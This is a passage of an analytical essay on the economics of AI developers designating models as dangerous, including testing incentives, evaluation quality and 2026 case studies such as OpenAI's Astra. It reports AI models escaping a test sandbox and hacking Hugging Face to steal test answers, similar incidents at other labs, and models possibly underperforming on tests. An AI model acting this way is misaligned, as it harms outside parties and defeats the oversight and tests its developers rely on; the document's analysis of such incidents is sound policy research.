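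Barnett's argument still has some force, because the company would have a great deal to lose in absolute terms. If the capability would certainly cause the catastrophe and safeguards would certainly prevent it, the company's cutoff would be only 0.05%. Society's would be 0.001%, but the gap would have no effect if the company couldn't get the probability below 0.05%, because it would then designate the model anyway.

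But H also depends on the chance that the capability leads to a catastrophe that safeguards would have prevented. If that chance is 1 in 1,000, H falls to $100 billion and the company's share to $1 billion. The cutoffs are then 33% for the company and 1% for society. Fear of a shared catastrophe therefore restrains a developer most when it thinks the capability is fairly likely to cause one.

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, makes the reply formally, with two competitors that can each deploy a very powerful AI system. Deployment costs I, succeeds safely with probability π and wins a prize worth V. If it fails, each competitor loses D. A competitor that counts its own ruin in full should deploy only if

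πV > I + (1 − π)D

For the two competitors together, the last term is 2(1 − π)D. Suppose deployment costs $10 billion, has a 90% chance of being safe, and would cost each competitor $1 trillion if it failed. A competitor acting alone needs a prize of about $122 billion, while the two jointly should require about $233 billion. Tan's social calculation includes only the competitors. If failure would also cost everyone else $98 trillion, the required prize would be about $11 trillion.

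Tan also finds that D can drop out of the decision. If each competitor believes that its rival will deploy an equally risky system if it holds back, it expects the same ruin either way. This depends on the rival being equally ready to deploy and equally reckless. A developer that could delay the catastrophe by waiting, or persuade its rival to wait too, would still have reason to consider D.

Even people with a lot to lose may ignore their own contribution to a shared risk. In Pinter's *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026), firms invest in AI agents that may divert computing power to unauthorised tasks, which raises the chance of a loss to the whole economy. Investors take this possible loss into account, but each treats its probability as fixed because a single small firm can hardly change it. In the version with one industry, a small coordinated cut in AI capacity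 can therefore make people better off. The assumption that each firm has little effect on the risk suits a market of many small firms better than the frontier of AI, where one company's decision could noticeably change the risk.

The answer depends on how widely the gains from avoiding over-designation are spread. If they mostly went to the public, as Barnett suggests, β would be small and might be close to α. If the developer bore 1% of the harm and 5% of the loss, for example, its cutoff, expressed as odds, would be only five times society's. But the developer collects revenue from an earlier release and may gain a lasting lead over its rivals. Even if people share the long-run benefits of AI widely, one company can take much of the gain from releasing a particular model three months sooner.

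### AI deployment when breaches harm outsiders

Choi (2026), in *The Security Cost of Intelligence*, studies a similar gap among firms that use AI in their own operations. The firm chooses how widely to deploy AI, written here as a, and how much to spend on security, d. Its profit is

(θ + μ)a − a²/2 − [a/(a + d)] × λaθ − d

Here θ is how capable the AI is, μ is how well prepared the firm is to use it, and λ is how damaging a breach would be. The probability of a breach is a/(a + d), which rises with deployment, a, and falls with security spending, d. Choi assumes that firms give more capable systems more access to their data and operations without adequate controls, so the damage from a breach, λaθ, rises with capability. Better controls would weaken this link.

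A breach can also hurt customers, partners and infrastructure. Choi multiplies the damage by 1 + e to include these losses. In the terms used here, the firm's share of the harm is 1/(1 + e), and it bears all the lost productivity from deploying less, so β is 1. When it is worth spending money on security, the firm's best level of deployment is

θ + μ + 1 − 2√(λθ)

A social planner would use (1 + e)λ in place of λ, and would therefore deploy less.

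Choi's numerical example sets θ and μ to 2 and scales λ to IBM's figures for the average cost of a data breach in each industry. The values of e are illustrative. For financial services, e is 1, meaning that outsiders bear half the damage. The firm chooses a deployment level of 1.84, while the formula gives 0.53 for a planner who controls both deployment and security. A regulator who controls only deployment would choose 0.26, and has to be stricter than the planner because the firm spends too little on security. In healthcare, where e is 1.5, the firm chooses 1.00 and the regulator would allow no deployment at all.

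The financial services firm bears half the harm, compared with 2% in the running example, yet it still deploys about three and a half times as much AI as it should.

At a capability of 2, a slightly more capable system leads the financial firm to deploy more, because the extra productivity outweighs the firm's own extra breach costs. The planner would deploy less, because the extra productivity doesn't outweigh those costs plus the extra damage to outsiders. If frontier developers face a similar pattern, progress in AI could widen the gap between their choices and the socially optimal ones.

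In Choi's model, the firm knows how capable its AI is, so there is no equivalent of an uncertain test result. The size of the gap also depends on the model's formula for breaches and on the chosen values. Only the direction of the error carries over to designation.

### When a developer designates too readily

The developer's cutoff falls below society's when the developer bears a larger share of the harm than of the loss. If it still bears 2% of the harm but only 1% of the loss, its cutoff is about 0.25%, half of society's. This could happen if safeguards mainly inconvenience users who pay little or nothing, while a scandal would badly damage the developer.

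A developer may also profit from restricting access. Commey points out that a developer that keeps a model on its own servers protects its subscription revenue, collects usage data, and makes customers more dependent on it. These gains remain even if the restriction does nothing for security. A developer that receives them, and ignores the defensive work outsiders could have done with the model, may restrict access more than is socially optimal.

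Suppose restriction brings the developer an extra profit of R whether or not the capability is present. Over-designation then costs it βL − R and correct designation gains it αH + R, so its cutoff becomes

(βL − R) / (βL + αH)

In the running example, an extra profit of $0.3 billion lowers the developer's cutoff from 11.1% to 4.4%, closer to society's. The two cutoffs match only when the profit reaches about $0.48 billion, nearly all of the $0.5 billion that over-designation would otherwise cost the developer. Above $0.5 billion, the developer would designate every model, however well it did in testing.

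Commey's formal model compares four ways to release an AI model: controlled access, early access for selected defenders followed by public release, publishing the weights with safeguards, and publishing them with minimal restrictions. Attackers and defenders who can't use the restricted model look for substitutes, for example by stealing the weights or using a foreign model. Commey assumes that each group has a constant chance of finding a substitute at any moment, that neither group's success affects the other's, and that a substitute is either adequate or useless.

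Restriction gives skilled attackers an advantage if they find substitutes faster than defenders do. In the baseline case, skilled attackers take about 1.05 years on average to find one, and defenders take 1.43. After one year of restriction, 61% of skilled attackers would have a substitute, compared with 50% of defenders. But public release would also help less skilled attackers who would never have found a substitute, and nobody can recall published weights.

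Early access for defenders did best in the baseline case, narrowly ahead of publishing the weights with safeguards. Commey then tried 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Publishing with safeguards was best in 43.6% of them, early access for defenders in 31.3%, controlled access in 18.3%, and minimal restrictions in 6.8%. These percentages aren't probabilities, and they depend heavily on the ranges Commey chose. For example, controlled access was best in 7.7% of combinations when the ranges were narrower and 32.3% when they were wider.

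These rankings are from society's point of view. Commey writes a private developer's objective as profit minus the developer's share of the harm, but uses only words to discuss how the developer would behave. The model therefore shows that restriction can be harmful, but not how often developers restrict too much. Commey also describes the opposite failure, in which a company publishes an AI model's weights to undercut a competitor or establish a technical standard while other people bear the harm from misuse.

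Pinter finds another way that private incentives can produce too little AI. In an example with two industries, software and consumer devices, more AI in the device industry makes devices more plentiful and software relatively scarce. The price of software rises, which gives AI agents in the software industry more reason to do useful work. Unauthorised activity falls across the economy, but device makers ignore this benefit when deciding how much to invest. Pinter constructed the example to show that the reversal is possible, and the reversal disappears if customers can easily substitute one product for the other.

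In the test-score example, a cutoff that is too low adds less to the expected loss than one that is too high by the same factor. A developer whose cutoff is a fifth of society's, measured in odds, adds $0.12 billion to the expected loss per model, while one whose cutoff is five times society's adds $0.41 billion. This comparison takes H and L as given. But if safeguards mostly delay defenders while skilled attackers find substitutes, H is smaller and L is larger, so society's cutoff should be higher.

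## Does the same gap change how much a developer tests?

A developer also chooses how much evidence to collect before it decides. Testing uses staff and computing power and can delay a release, so the developer will weigh these drawbacks against the gain it expects from the results. Because the developer bears little of the harm from a missed capability, it gains less than society does from finding one.

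### What a test is worth

A test is worth running only if its result could change the decision. *The Use of Diagnostic Tests*, a guide for doctors, gives the example of a man with chest pain typical of heart disease, who has a 90% chance of having it. An abnormal exercise test would raise the chance to 98%, and a normal one would lower it to 76%. Most doctors would start treatment even at 76%, so they have little reason to order the test.

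The value of information is how much a test reduces expected loss by improving the decision. It is easiest to calculate for a perfect test, which always shows whether the capability is present. Without the test, the decision-maker expects to lose pH by releasing the model undesignated or (1 − p)L by designating it, and picks the option with the smaller loss. A perfect test removes that loss, so its value is the smaller of pH and (1 − p)L.

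Suppose a model has a 2% chance of having the capability. In the running example, society expects to lose $4 billion by releasing the model and $0.98 billion by designating it, so a perfect test is worth $0.98 billion to society. The developer expects to lose $0.08 billion by releasing the model and $0.49 billion by designating it, so the same test is worth $0.08 billion to the developer, about a twelfth as much. If the test cost $0.2 billion, including the cost of delay, society should buy it but the developer would not.

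Without a test, society would also designate this model, because 2% is above its cutoff of 0.5%, while the developer would release it, because 2% is below its cutoff of 11.1%. Society would therefore use the test to spare harmless models from safeguards, while the developer would use it only to catch dangerous ones. But when the developer decides, the alternative to testing is release, so a perfect test would save society the full $4 billion, of which the developer would gain 2%.

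### When to act without testing

Real tests make mistakes, which creates a second reason not to test. Pauker and Kassirer (1980), in *Threshold Approach to Clinical Decision Making*, extended their treatment rule to cover imperfect tests. Under the extended rule, a doctor should test only when the probability of disease lies between two thresholds. Below the lower one, the doctor should neither test nor treat, because even a bad result would probably be a false alarm. Above the higher one, the doctor should treat without testing, because even a good result would not be reassuring enough.

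For an AI model, suppose a test detects a share d of dangerous models, wrongly flags a share f of harmless ones, and costs T. Compared with releasing the model untested, testing averts pdH of expected harm, but costs (1 − p)fL in false alarms plus T. It is therefore better than release when p is above

(fL + T) / (dH + fL)

Compared with designating the model untested, testing saves (1 − p)(1 − f)L on harmless models, but costs p(1 − d)H in missed capabilities plus T. It is better than designation when p is below

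[(1 − f)L − T] / [(1 − f)L + (1 − d)H]

The table shows results for a test that detects 90% of dangerous models, wrongly flags 10% of harmless ones, and costs $10 million. The developer's row uses the developer's own shares of H and L and assumes the developer pays for the whole test.

| | Release untested | Test | Designate untested |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Society** | below 0.06% | 0.06% to 4.3% | above 4.3% |
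| **Developer** | below 1.6% | 1.6% to 52% | above 52% |

The developer tests models over a higher range of probabilities of danger than society would. It tests too little when a dangerous capability seems unlikely, which is when testing is most useful to society. It also tests models that are so likely to be dangerous that society would designate them without testing them.

### What the developer controls

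One choice in testing is how much effort to put into elicitation, or drawing out a model's full ability. In the earlier test-score example, dangerous models scored 2 on average and harmless ones 0. Suppose better elicitation raises the dangerous models' average to 3, and the developer keeps its own probability cutoff. The developer's expected loss per model falls by about $53 million, while society's falls by about $1.8 billion. If the improvement cost $100 million in expert time and delay, the developer would not pay for it.

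Elicitation can change a model's score substantially. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (Zach Stein-Perlman, 2025) gives examples. On one group of AI research tasks, Anthropic reported a score of 0.21 for Claude Sonnet 3.6, but METR, an independent evaluator, had measured 0.51 for the same model. Google DeepMind's score on its only test of AI research ability rose from about 0.15 to about 0.72 when it recalculated the score to allow several attempts.

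Stein-Perlman chose these examples because they were bad, and Anthropic said its scores weren't directly comparable with METR's. The examples show that a developer can report a score far below what its model can achieve, but they don't show why, since a lack of time would have the same result as a lack of interest. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) blames incentives more directly. It argues that companies design evaluations to confirm that a model is ready to launch, when they should be trying to find as many failures as possible.

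A developer also chooses how many trials to run. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of having a dangerous capability, and a model with the capability solves one test problem in ten while a model without it solves none. Each failed attempt multiplies the odds that the capability is present by 0.9. After seven failures in a row, the probability is below the developer's cutoff, so the developer can stop testing and release the model. The socially optimal cutoff requires 38 failures in a row. A dangerous model has a 48% chance of failing the first seven problems, but a 2% chance of failing all 38. If the initial probability were 5%, it would already be below the developer's cutoff, and the developer would need no trials.

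These calculations assume independent attempts. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* warns that an expert who sends a hundred prompts, adapting each to the last answer, has run only one trial. It also shows that the number of prompts required grows quickly as the dangerous behaviour becomes rarer. Suppose a missed danger is 100 times as bad as a needless delay, the initial odds are even, and the evaluator wants to distinguish a harmful-output rate of 1% from a rate of 0.5%. This takes 915 prompts without a harmful answer. Distinguishing a rate of 1 in 10,000 from half that rate takes 92,097. A few well-designed expert campaigns can provide as much evidence as thousands of fixed prompts, but experts are scarce.

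A developer also chooses when to stop testing. *Research and the Approval Process* (Henry and Ottaviani, 2019) models a company that pays for drug trials and gains the same amount from approval whether or not the drug is good. If the company controls the research and can apply for approval only once, it stops as soon as the evidence is just strong enough to persuade the regulator. Until then it keeps testing, unless success becomes too unlikely to justify the expense. If research is free and delay causes no loss, every good drug gets approved, but so do too many bad ones. An AI developer that makes its own designation decision has no regulator to persuade, so it can stop at its own, higher cutoff.

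Stopping after a good result misleads readers if the developer omits the earlier failures or chooses the number of attempts afterwards, but not if readers see every result and know how the tests were related. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) therefore recommends that evaluators fix the number of attempts in advance and report how the success rate changes as attempts accumulate.

The wording of a capability threshold also affects testing. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) notes that thresholds can be too abstract to test directly. The developer therefore chooses both the stand-in tasks and the pass mark. If it doesn't set the pass mark in advance, it can decide what a high score means after seeing it. Stein-Perlman's main complaint was that companies didn't say which results would change their minds. OpenAI, for example, said that its models had not done well enough on professional-level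 hacking challenges to count as dangerous, although one had solved 70% of them. If no score would lead to designation, the test has no value for that decision.

### Tests that fall behind the models

*Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) presents a theoretical model of what happens when developers stop building harder tests. It places danger on a scale from 0 to 10 and gives the tests a detection rate at each level. The developer's estimate of an AI model's danger is the highest level that any test detects. If the detection rate is a constant r and an AI model has passed a capability threshold by a distance x, the chance that no test has detected this is exp(−rx). If the rate varies, rx is replaced by the sum, over each stretch of the scale between the threshold and the AI model's level, of that stretch's rate times its length.

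In one scenario, the threshold is at level 5 and r is constant. By the time models reach level 10, the chance of having missed the crossing is just under 10%. That chance rises to 40% if testing becomes much weaker above level 6, and it exceeds 80% if the threshold is also above level 6.

Bova and colleagues then suppose that competition causes investment in new tests to collapse. The early tests keep working for a while, so the estimates look accurate until AI models outgrow those tests. The error then grows suddenly. The assumption of a collapse comes from other models of technology races, and the detection rates are illustrative. Their model also ignores false positives. It helps show why tests that worked well on earlier AI models may later fail, but it is less useful for estimating how many capabilities developers have missed.

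Competition affects how much a developer tests mainly through the cost of testing, T. At a 2% probability of danger, the developer's gain from a perfect test is its share of the harm averted, which doesn't depend on how much business it would lose by over-designating. But if each week of testing lets a rival get ahead, T rises and the developer runs fewer tests.

### Weak evidence or a high cutoff?

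A developer that understates the odds of a dangerous capability by a factor of 25 but applies society's cutoff would designate the same models as one that estimates the odds correctly but uses a cutoff 25 times as high. An outsider who sees only the designations therefore can't tell whether a developer's evidence is biased or its cutoff is too high.

The remedies differ, however, because better tests would help only the first developer make the decisions society wants. The second would keep releasing models that it knew society would designate. An outsider can start to tell which kind of developer it is dealing with by asking for the developer's probability and cutoff separately, preferably before the test results arrive. If the developer says that a model has an 8% chance of having the capability and releases it without extra safeguards, its cutoff is above 8%. If it says the chance is 0.2%,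 the outsider needs to examine the tests.

One way to do this is to test a positive control, a model already known to have the capability. If a testing procedure usually fails to find the capability in that model, failing to find it in a new model is weak evidence that the new model lacks it. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* recommends publishing this detection rate, the false-alarm rate, the number of independent trials, and how bad a missed capability is compared with a false alarm. The first three describe the strength of the evidence, and the last largely determines the cutoff. Even a good control can mislead if the new model recognises tests and underperforms on them while the control does not.

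Outsiders can also repeat the tests. If they get much higher scores, the developer's evidence was probably weak. If they get similar scores but would have designated the model, the disagreement is about the cutoff or how to interpret the scores. Repeating the tests requires time and access. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that outside evaluators often get days rather than weeks, and that two of them had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The paper argues that more access would reduce both kinds of error, because evaluators could find hidden abilities and rerun tests that had overstated the danger.

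Evaluators have also begun to work inside the companies. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes a pilot in March 2026 in which one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents, and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. New findings from so little outside effort suggest that Anthropic had not run every worthwhile test, though the pilot concerned safeguards, not the designation of a dangerous capability. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have since committed to giving independent evaluators employee-like access.

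### When a developer tests more than society needs

A developer that would otherwise have to designate a model has a strong reason to look for a favourable result. Suppose a model has a 15% chance of having the capability, and the developer can use the test that is right 90% of the time for both dangerous and harmless models. A clean result lowers the probability to 1.9%. Society would still designate the model, so the test is worth nothing to society. The developer would not, because 1.9% is below its cutoff, and the chance of avoiding designation makes the test worth about $0.32 billion to the developer.

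This extra testing can do harm. Without the test, the developer would designate the model, and society's expected loss would be $0.85 billion. With the test, the developer releases the model after a clean result, and that loss rises to about $3.1 billion. A perfect test could not have this effect, because the developer would never release a dangerous model by mistake.

Repeated testing creates a similar problem. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026) points out that if bad models sometimes pass a fixed test by luck, companies may submit many of them. If each has an independent 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one of 20 passes is 64%.

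How much a company tests also depends on whether it can hide bad results. *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) models firms whose products may harm their customers. Firms usually gain less than society from learning about the risks, because customers get part of the benefit, although firms can sometimes gain more. Firms test more if they can advertise good results and stay silent about bad ones. A duty to disclose makes them share more of what they know, but also leads them to learn less. The effect may be weaker for dangerous AI capabilities, because most victims aren't customers and can't respond to the results by refusing to buy.

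## Who paid in the designations made so far?

The theory predicts that a developer will want stronger evidence than society would before designating a model. Developers have announced only a few designations, and none of the announcements discussed here gives a probability, so outsiders have to infer the cutoffs from the decisions. The most informative cases are models that a developer designated on weak evidence, which suggests a low cutoff, or released despite strong evidence, which suggests a high one.

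### The Astra designation

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cybersecurity capability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company reached this conclusion the night before, after several days of tests and expert assessments. It had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, at High. Before it had a firm answer, OpenAI paused in-house work with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and began monitoring the model whenever it worked as an agent, including during training and testing.

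On 1 September, OpenAI designated Astra as Critical. Besides its perfect score on ExploitBench, OpenAI reported that Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on the 20 newer flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, and that it found and used two zero-days in the process. In the experts' tests on hardened software, Astra built one attack that broke out of a browser and ran commands on the underlying computer, and another that gave an ordinary operating system account full control.

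A model can qualify as Critical by developing working exploits for "many" hardened systems, or by planning and carrying out a new kind of attack when given a broad goal. OpenAI described only a handful of targets, so it must have either generalised from them or relied on the second criterion.

We can infer little about OpenAI's cutoff from the September decision. If OpenAI thought by then that Astra was 90% likely to have the capability, it would have designated the model whether its cutoff was 0.5%, 11% or 50%. The August decision is slightly more informative because OpenAI acted on preliminary results, but those results were already strong.

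### What the precautions cost

The cost of the designation is hard to separate out because OpenAI was tightening its security in response to both the designation and an incident in July, when other OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face during a test.

| Precaution | What prompted it | Who paid |
|---|---|---|
| Two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the newest models | The break-in | OpenAI, and users who waited longer for Astra |
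| Largest training run held back until 28 August | Both | OpenAI, and users of later models |
| Monitoring, at about 20% of the computing power it covers | Both | OpenAI |
| Advanced cybersecurity functions limited to a few testers | The designation | People who defend computer systems |
| Extra checks that can interrupt a task | Mainly the designation | Ordinary users |

Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding good results on tasks it attempts. The run OpenAI held back was for future versions of Astra. An OpenAI spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that Astra's release was delayed by some weeks because "everything was paused after Hugging Face", and that the company then took extra time to make the launch safe. The designation therefore explains only part of the delay. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, just under four weeks after its first announcement.

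The 20% figure comes from OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), which also reports "great cost and delays" to research but gives no dollar amount. At that rate, monitoring $100 million of computing costs OpenAI about $20 million. The monitoring requirement covers training and tests in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. From 7 August it also covered all other use of tools by Astra. OpenAI later extended monitoring to the released model and said it would not bill customers for the overhead, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

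Users lost work because the new checks could halt tasks unrelated to cybersecurity, especially long ones. In ChatGPT, a user might be able to review the flagged action and continue, but for businesses that connect their own software to the model, the task would stop. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* reports that OpenAI also acknowledged that the limits would prevent some agencies and companies from fixing weaknesses in their systems. TechRadar's *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity* reports that the staggered release annoyed enough customers that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised.

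OpenAI offset some of the defenders' losses. It promised $1 billion in subsidised security tools, training and technical support on the day it released Astra, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* (2026). The first recipients were to be American operators of essential services, such as water utilities, electricity grids and community banks.

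The promise probably costs OpenAI much less than $1 billion. *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis* (Forlini, 2026) cites a report that OpenAI sells computing at a 70% margin. If the full $1 billion were access valued at normal prices, OpenAI would spend about $300 million to supply it. The promise may also win OpenAI new customers.

If Astra has the capability, as the evidence suggests, all of these losses came from a correct designation. They still indicate the loss from over-designation, because OpenAI and its users would have borne much the same losses if Astra had turned out to be harmless. There is no total for either side, so β can't be calculated from them, but they show that the developer and its users each bear a real part of the loss.

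### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model could exploit security flaws. The models escaped their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face's servers to steal the answers, but Astra was not involved.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the intruder reached a limited set of internal datasets and several of the company's credentials, but that the company found no sign of tampering with the models and datasets it hosts for the public. Hugging Face rebuilt the compromised machines, replaced the stolen credentials, hired outside investigators and had staff working around the clock. It also advised its users to replace their access tokens, a small task for each user that adds up across a large platform. OpenAI's models had also got into four accounts on four other services.

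OpenAI had already rated GPT-5.6 Sol as High, so a missed designation doesn't fully explain the attack. OpenAI (2026) explained that it had deliberately reduced the models' refusals and left its usual safeguards off to measure their full ability. It believes those safeguards would have prevented the attack. The test environment also failed to contain the models, which found a previously unknown flaw in the software that supplied it with program packages. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had missed several earlier signs that its models were breaking out of such environments.

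Misjudging a capability did play a part. Constantin reports that OpenAI was not monitoring the model that escaped, and that the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, blamed this on underestimating what the model could do. But a High designation might not have helped, because it requires safeguards against misuse only before release, and OpenAI never intended to release this model. Only a Critical designation would have required safeguards during development.

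### How much of the harm has OpenAI borne?

OpenAI has probably borne a large part of the cost of this incident. By early August, it had used 3 million GPU-hours (hours of work by a single AI chip) to investigate it. Three infrastructure experts told Forlini that this computing was worth between $4 million and $15 million, and Forlini settles on about $7 million. Some of it may have come out of the existing research budget, in which case OpenAI postponed research instead of spending more money.

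Hugging Face's disclosure gives no figure for its own losses. If Hugging Face and the other services together lost $20 million, OpenAI's share of the total would be about a quarter counting only the investigation, compared with the 2% assumed in the running example. Including the two-week pause would raise OpenAI's share further.

OpenAI's share of the cost would be much lower in a disaster. If the models had broken into a chain of hospitals and done $2 billion of damage, a $7 million investigation would be about 0.35% of the total. Lawsuits and lost business would cost OpenAI more in that case, but it can't lose more than it has.

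The break-in was also unusually easy to trace. When Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, it did not know which model had attacked it. OpenAI discovered its own models' activity and took responsibility five days later. If criminals had used an OpenAI model, the two companies might never have traced the break-in to it.

Little of what OpenAI spent went to Hugging Face, the victim. Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, asked OpenAI to publish the full record of what its agents did and to provide $100 million of computing power so that Hugging Face's community could build defences. In late July, The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it* reported that OpenAI had agreed to neither. OpenAI did help with the investigation and gave Hugging Face access to models for security work. A pause that costs OpenAI $50 million deters it as much as paying Hugging Face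 $50 million in compensation would, although the pause leaves Hugging Face worse off than compensation would.

OpenAI may still have to pay more. California sued the company on 16 November, and the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the attack one of "80 known incidents" (The Straits Times, *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, 2026). The state alleges that OpenAI is a public nuisance. It also wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones (Boone, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026). That payment would be based on OpenAI's gains rather than Hugging Face's losses.

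OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified. The objection has some merit, since Anthropic found three cases of its own models doing the same thing, and a Meta model hacked an outside system after a testing company made a configuration mistake.

OpenAI considered Astra only weeks after the break-in, while its own investigation was still running, so it probably expected to bear a larger share of any future harm than it would have expected in June.

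### Designations without proof

Two designations in 2025 are harder to explain. In May, Anthropic applied its stricter standard to Claude Opus 4 without having found that the model needed it. In August, OpenAI treated GPT-5 as High in biology and chemistry, although it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm. Both companies seem to have used a low cutoff, and neither decision followed a public disaster.

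This is consistent with the theory, which predicts that a developer's cutoff will be higher than society's, not that it will be high. If safeguards are cheap enough, both cutoffs are low. Suppose needless safeguards would cost $40 million instead of $1 billion, and the developer would still pay half. With the other numbers in the running example unchanged, the developer's cutoff is 0.5% and society's is 0.02%. The odds at the developer's cutoff are still 25 times the odds at society's, but both would designate a model with a 5% chance of having the capability.

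The low cost of the safeguards is probably a large part of the explanation. Few paying customers ask about biological weapons, so a filter that blocks a narrow set of such requests loses the developer little business. Anthropic's security controls also protect the weights of Claude Opus 4 from theft, which a company would want even if the model were harmless.

Concern for reputation could have lowered the cutoff too. If a developer expected a biological attack involving its model to cut its market value by $20 billion, on top of the $4 billion it would bear in the running example, its cutoff would fall from 11.1% to about 2%. The evidence from polluters suggests harm to outsiders does little damage to a company's reputation, but AI companies may be more exposed. OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public in 2026, and Forlini expects OpenAI's handling of the break-in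 to affect its opening share price.

The people in charge may also have acted from conviction. In the earlier calculation, giving strangers' losses even a tenth of the weight of the company's own lowers the cutoff to 2.3%. Conviction is hard to detect while precautions are cheap, so a better test is whether a company still takes them when they become expensive. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI's slowdown in August 2026 was the first time it had paused parts of its development over safety. The slowdown was costly, but OpenAI also had selfish reasons to avoid a second break-in.

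Anthropic's record is mixed. In June 2026 it released a safer version of Mythos, its model with the strongest cybersecurity skills, and one of its managers described the company as "deliberately more conservative". But in February it had withdrawn a commitment to pause training if its models became more capable than it could control. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* quotes Anthropic's reasoning that if one developer paused while less careful ones carried on, the world could end up "less safe".

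In the theory's terms, Anthropic was arguing that H is smaller than it looks because rivals would cause some of the harm anyway. If so, society's cutoff should rise as well as the developer's. But a developer that pauses also loses customers to those rivals, which raises only its own cutoff and gives it a motive to believe the argument about harm.

Publicity is a weaker explanation. Calling a model dangerous advertises how powerful it is, and OpenAI gave the news about Astra to a journalist before announcing it. But a developer can advertise a model's power by publishing its test scores, without paying for safeguards or making customers wait. Publicity may offset some of the cost of designation, but probably not most of it.

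Fear of regulation is a more plausible motive in 2026 than in 2025. While OpenAI was assessing Astra, the US government was working out how to evaluate models before release, and OpenAI voluntarily told the administration about the delay. *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (Office of Rep. Lieu, 2026) also describes a growing effort in Congress to introduce an "AI Kill Switch" bill after the security incidents. The decisions on Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5 came about a year before these events.

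### Models that developers may have rated too low

Some decisions point the other way. In one common test of hacking ability, the model must retrieve a piece of text hidden in a vulnerable system. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* reports that scores on such tests rose from 27% for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max that November. OpenAI then began planning as though each new model could reach High in cybersecurity, but it did not treat a released model as High until February 2026. Stein-Perlman had already criticised OpenAI for dismissing a 70% score on professional-level challenges.

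OpenAI therefore designated GPT-5 in biology without definitive evidence, but released GPT-5.1-Codex-Max without a High designation in cybersecurity despite its score. A possible reason, according to the theory, is that restrictions on hacking hinder programmers and security staff, who are valuable customers, while restrictions on biological weapons affect very few paying customers. The developer's loss from a needless designation is larger in cybersecurity, so its cutoff there should be higher. However, the evidence in cybersecurity may have been weaker, since these puzzles are much easier than breaking into a well-defended company, and a model could solve most of them without being close to High.

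The rating of GPT-5.6 Sol is also questionable. OpenAI still described it as High on 7 August, after the break-in. A model can reach Critical by planning and carrying out a new kind of attack on hardened targets given only a broad goal, and the July attack resembles that description. The models had to solve a set of test problems, and they inferred for themselves that Hugging Face might hold the answers and worked out how to get in.

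OpenAI could reply that the unreleased model was more capable than GPT-5.6 Sol and may have done the hardest parts, or that Hugging Face was not a hardened target, since the attackers got in through weaknesses in how the company processed uploaded datasets. The threshold's wording is compatible with either view, so the case doesn't clearly show that the cutoff was high.

The public record probably makes developers look more cautious than they are. A company that designates a model has to explain the new restrictions to its customers, so the decision becomes news. A company that releases a model without designating it has much less to explain, so the decision may go unnoticed even if the company privately thought the model was fairly likely to have a dangerous capability.

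## How can mass deaths be weighed against lost revenue?

The cutoff depends on H divided by L, so H and L have to be in the same unit. L is mostly lost sales, lost work and extra expense, which companies already count in dollars. H may consist mainly of deaths. The running example assumed an H of $200 billion, but an analyst who starts from a forecast of deaths needs a dollar value for preventing a death.

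### The value of a statistical life

Governments face the same problem when they decide whether a safer road junction is worth its cost. They use the value of a statistical life, which is the sum people pay for small reductions in their risk of death, scaled up to one expected death. Suppose 100,000 people would each pay $142 to remove a 1-in-100,000 risk of dying this year. Together they would pay $14.2 million to prevent, on average, one death.

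Economists infer the monetary value of preventing a death from how much people are paid to take risks and how much they spend to reduce them. Dangerous jobs tend to pay more than safer jobs that need similar skills. If workers earn an extra $1,420 a year for an extra 1-in-10,000 risk of death, then 10,000 workers together receive an extra $14.2 million for one additional expected death. Similarly, someone who buys a $71 safety device that cuts their risk of death by 1 in 200,000 is paying at a rate of $14.2 million per death prevented. These estimates assume that people know the risks, and workers with few alternatives may accept danger for less than they would otherwise demand.

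The wages and prices in these examples are invented, but $14.2 million is the current American value of a statistical life. It comes from the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), which the department last updated in March 2026.

Suppose a missed capability would lead to 10,000 expected deaths, all of which safeguards would prevent. If each death is valued at $14.2 million, designation averts $142 billion of harm. H is $141 billion after subtracting the $1 billion cost of correct designation. With L still at $1 billion, society's cutoff is 1/142, or 0.7%. The developer bears 2% of H and half of L, so its cutoff is 15%.

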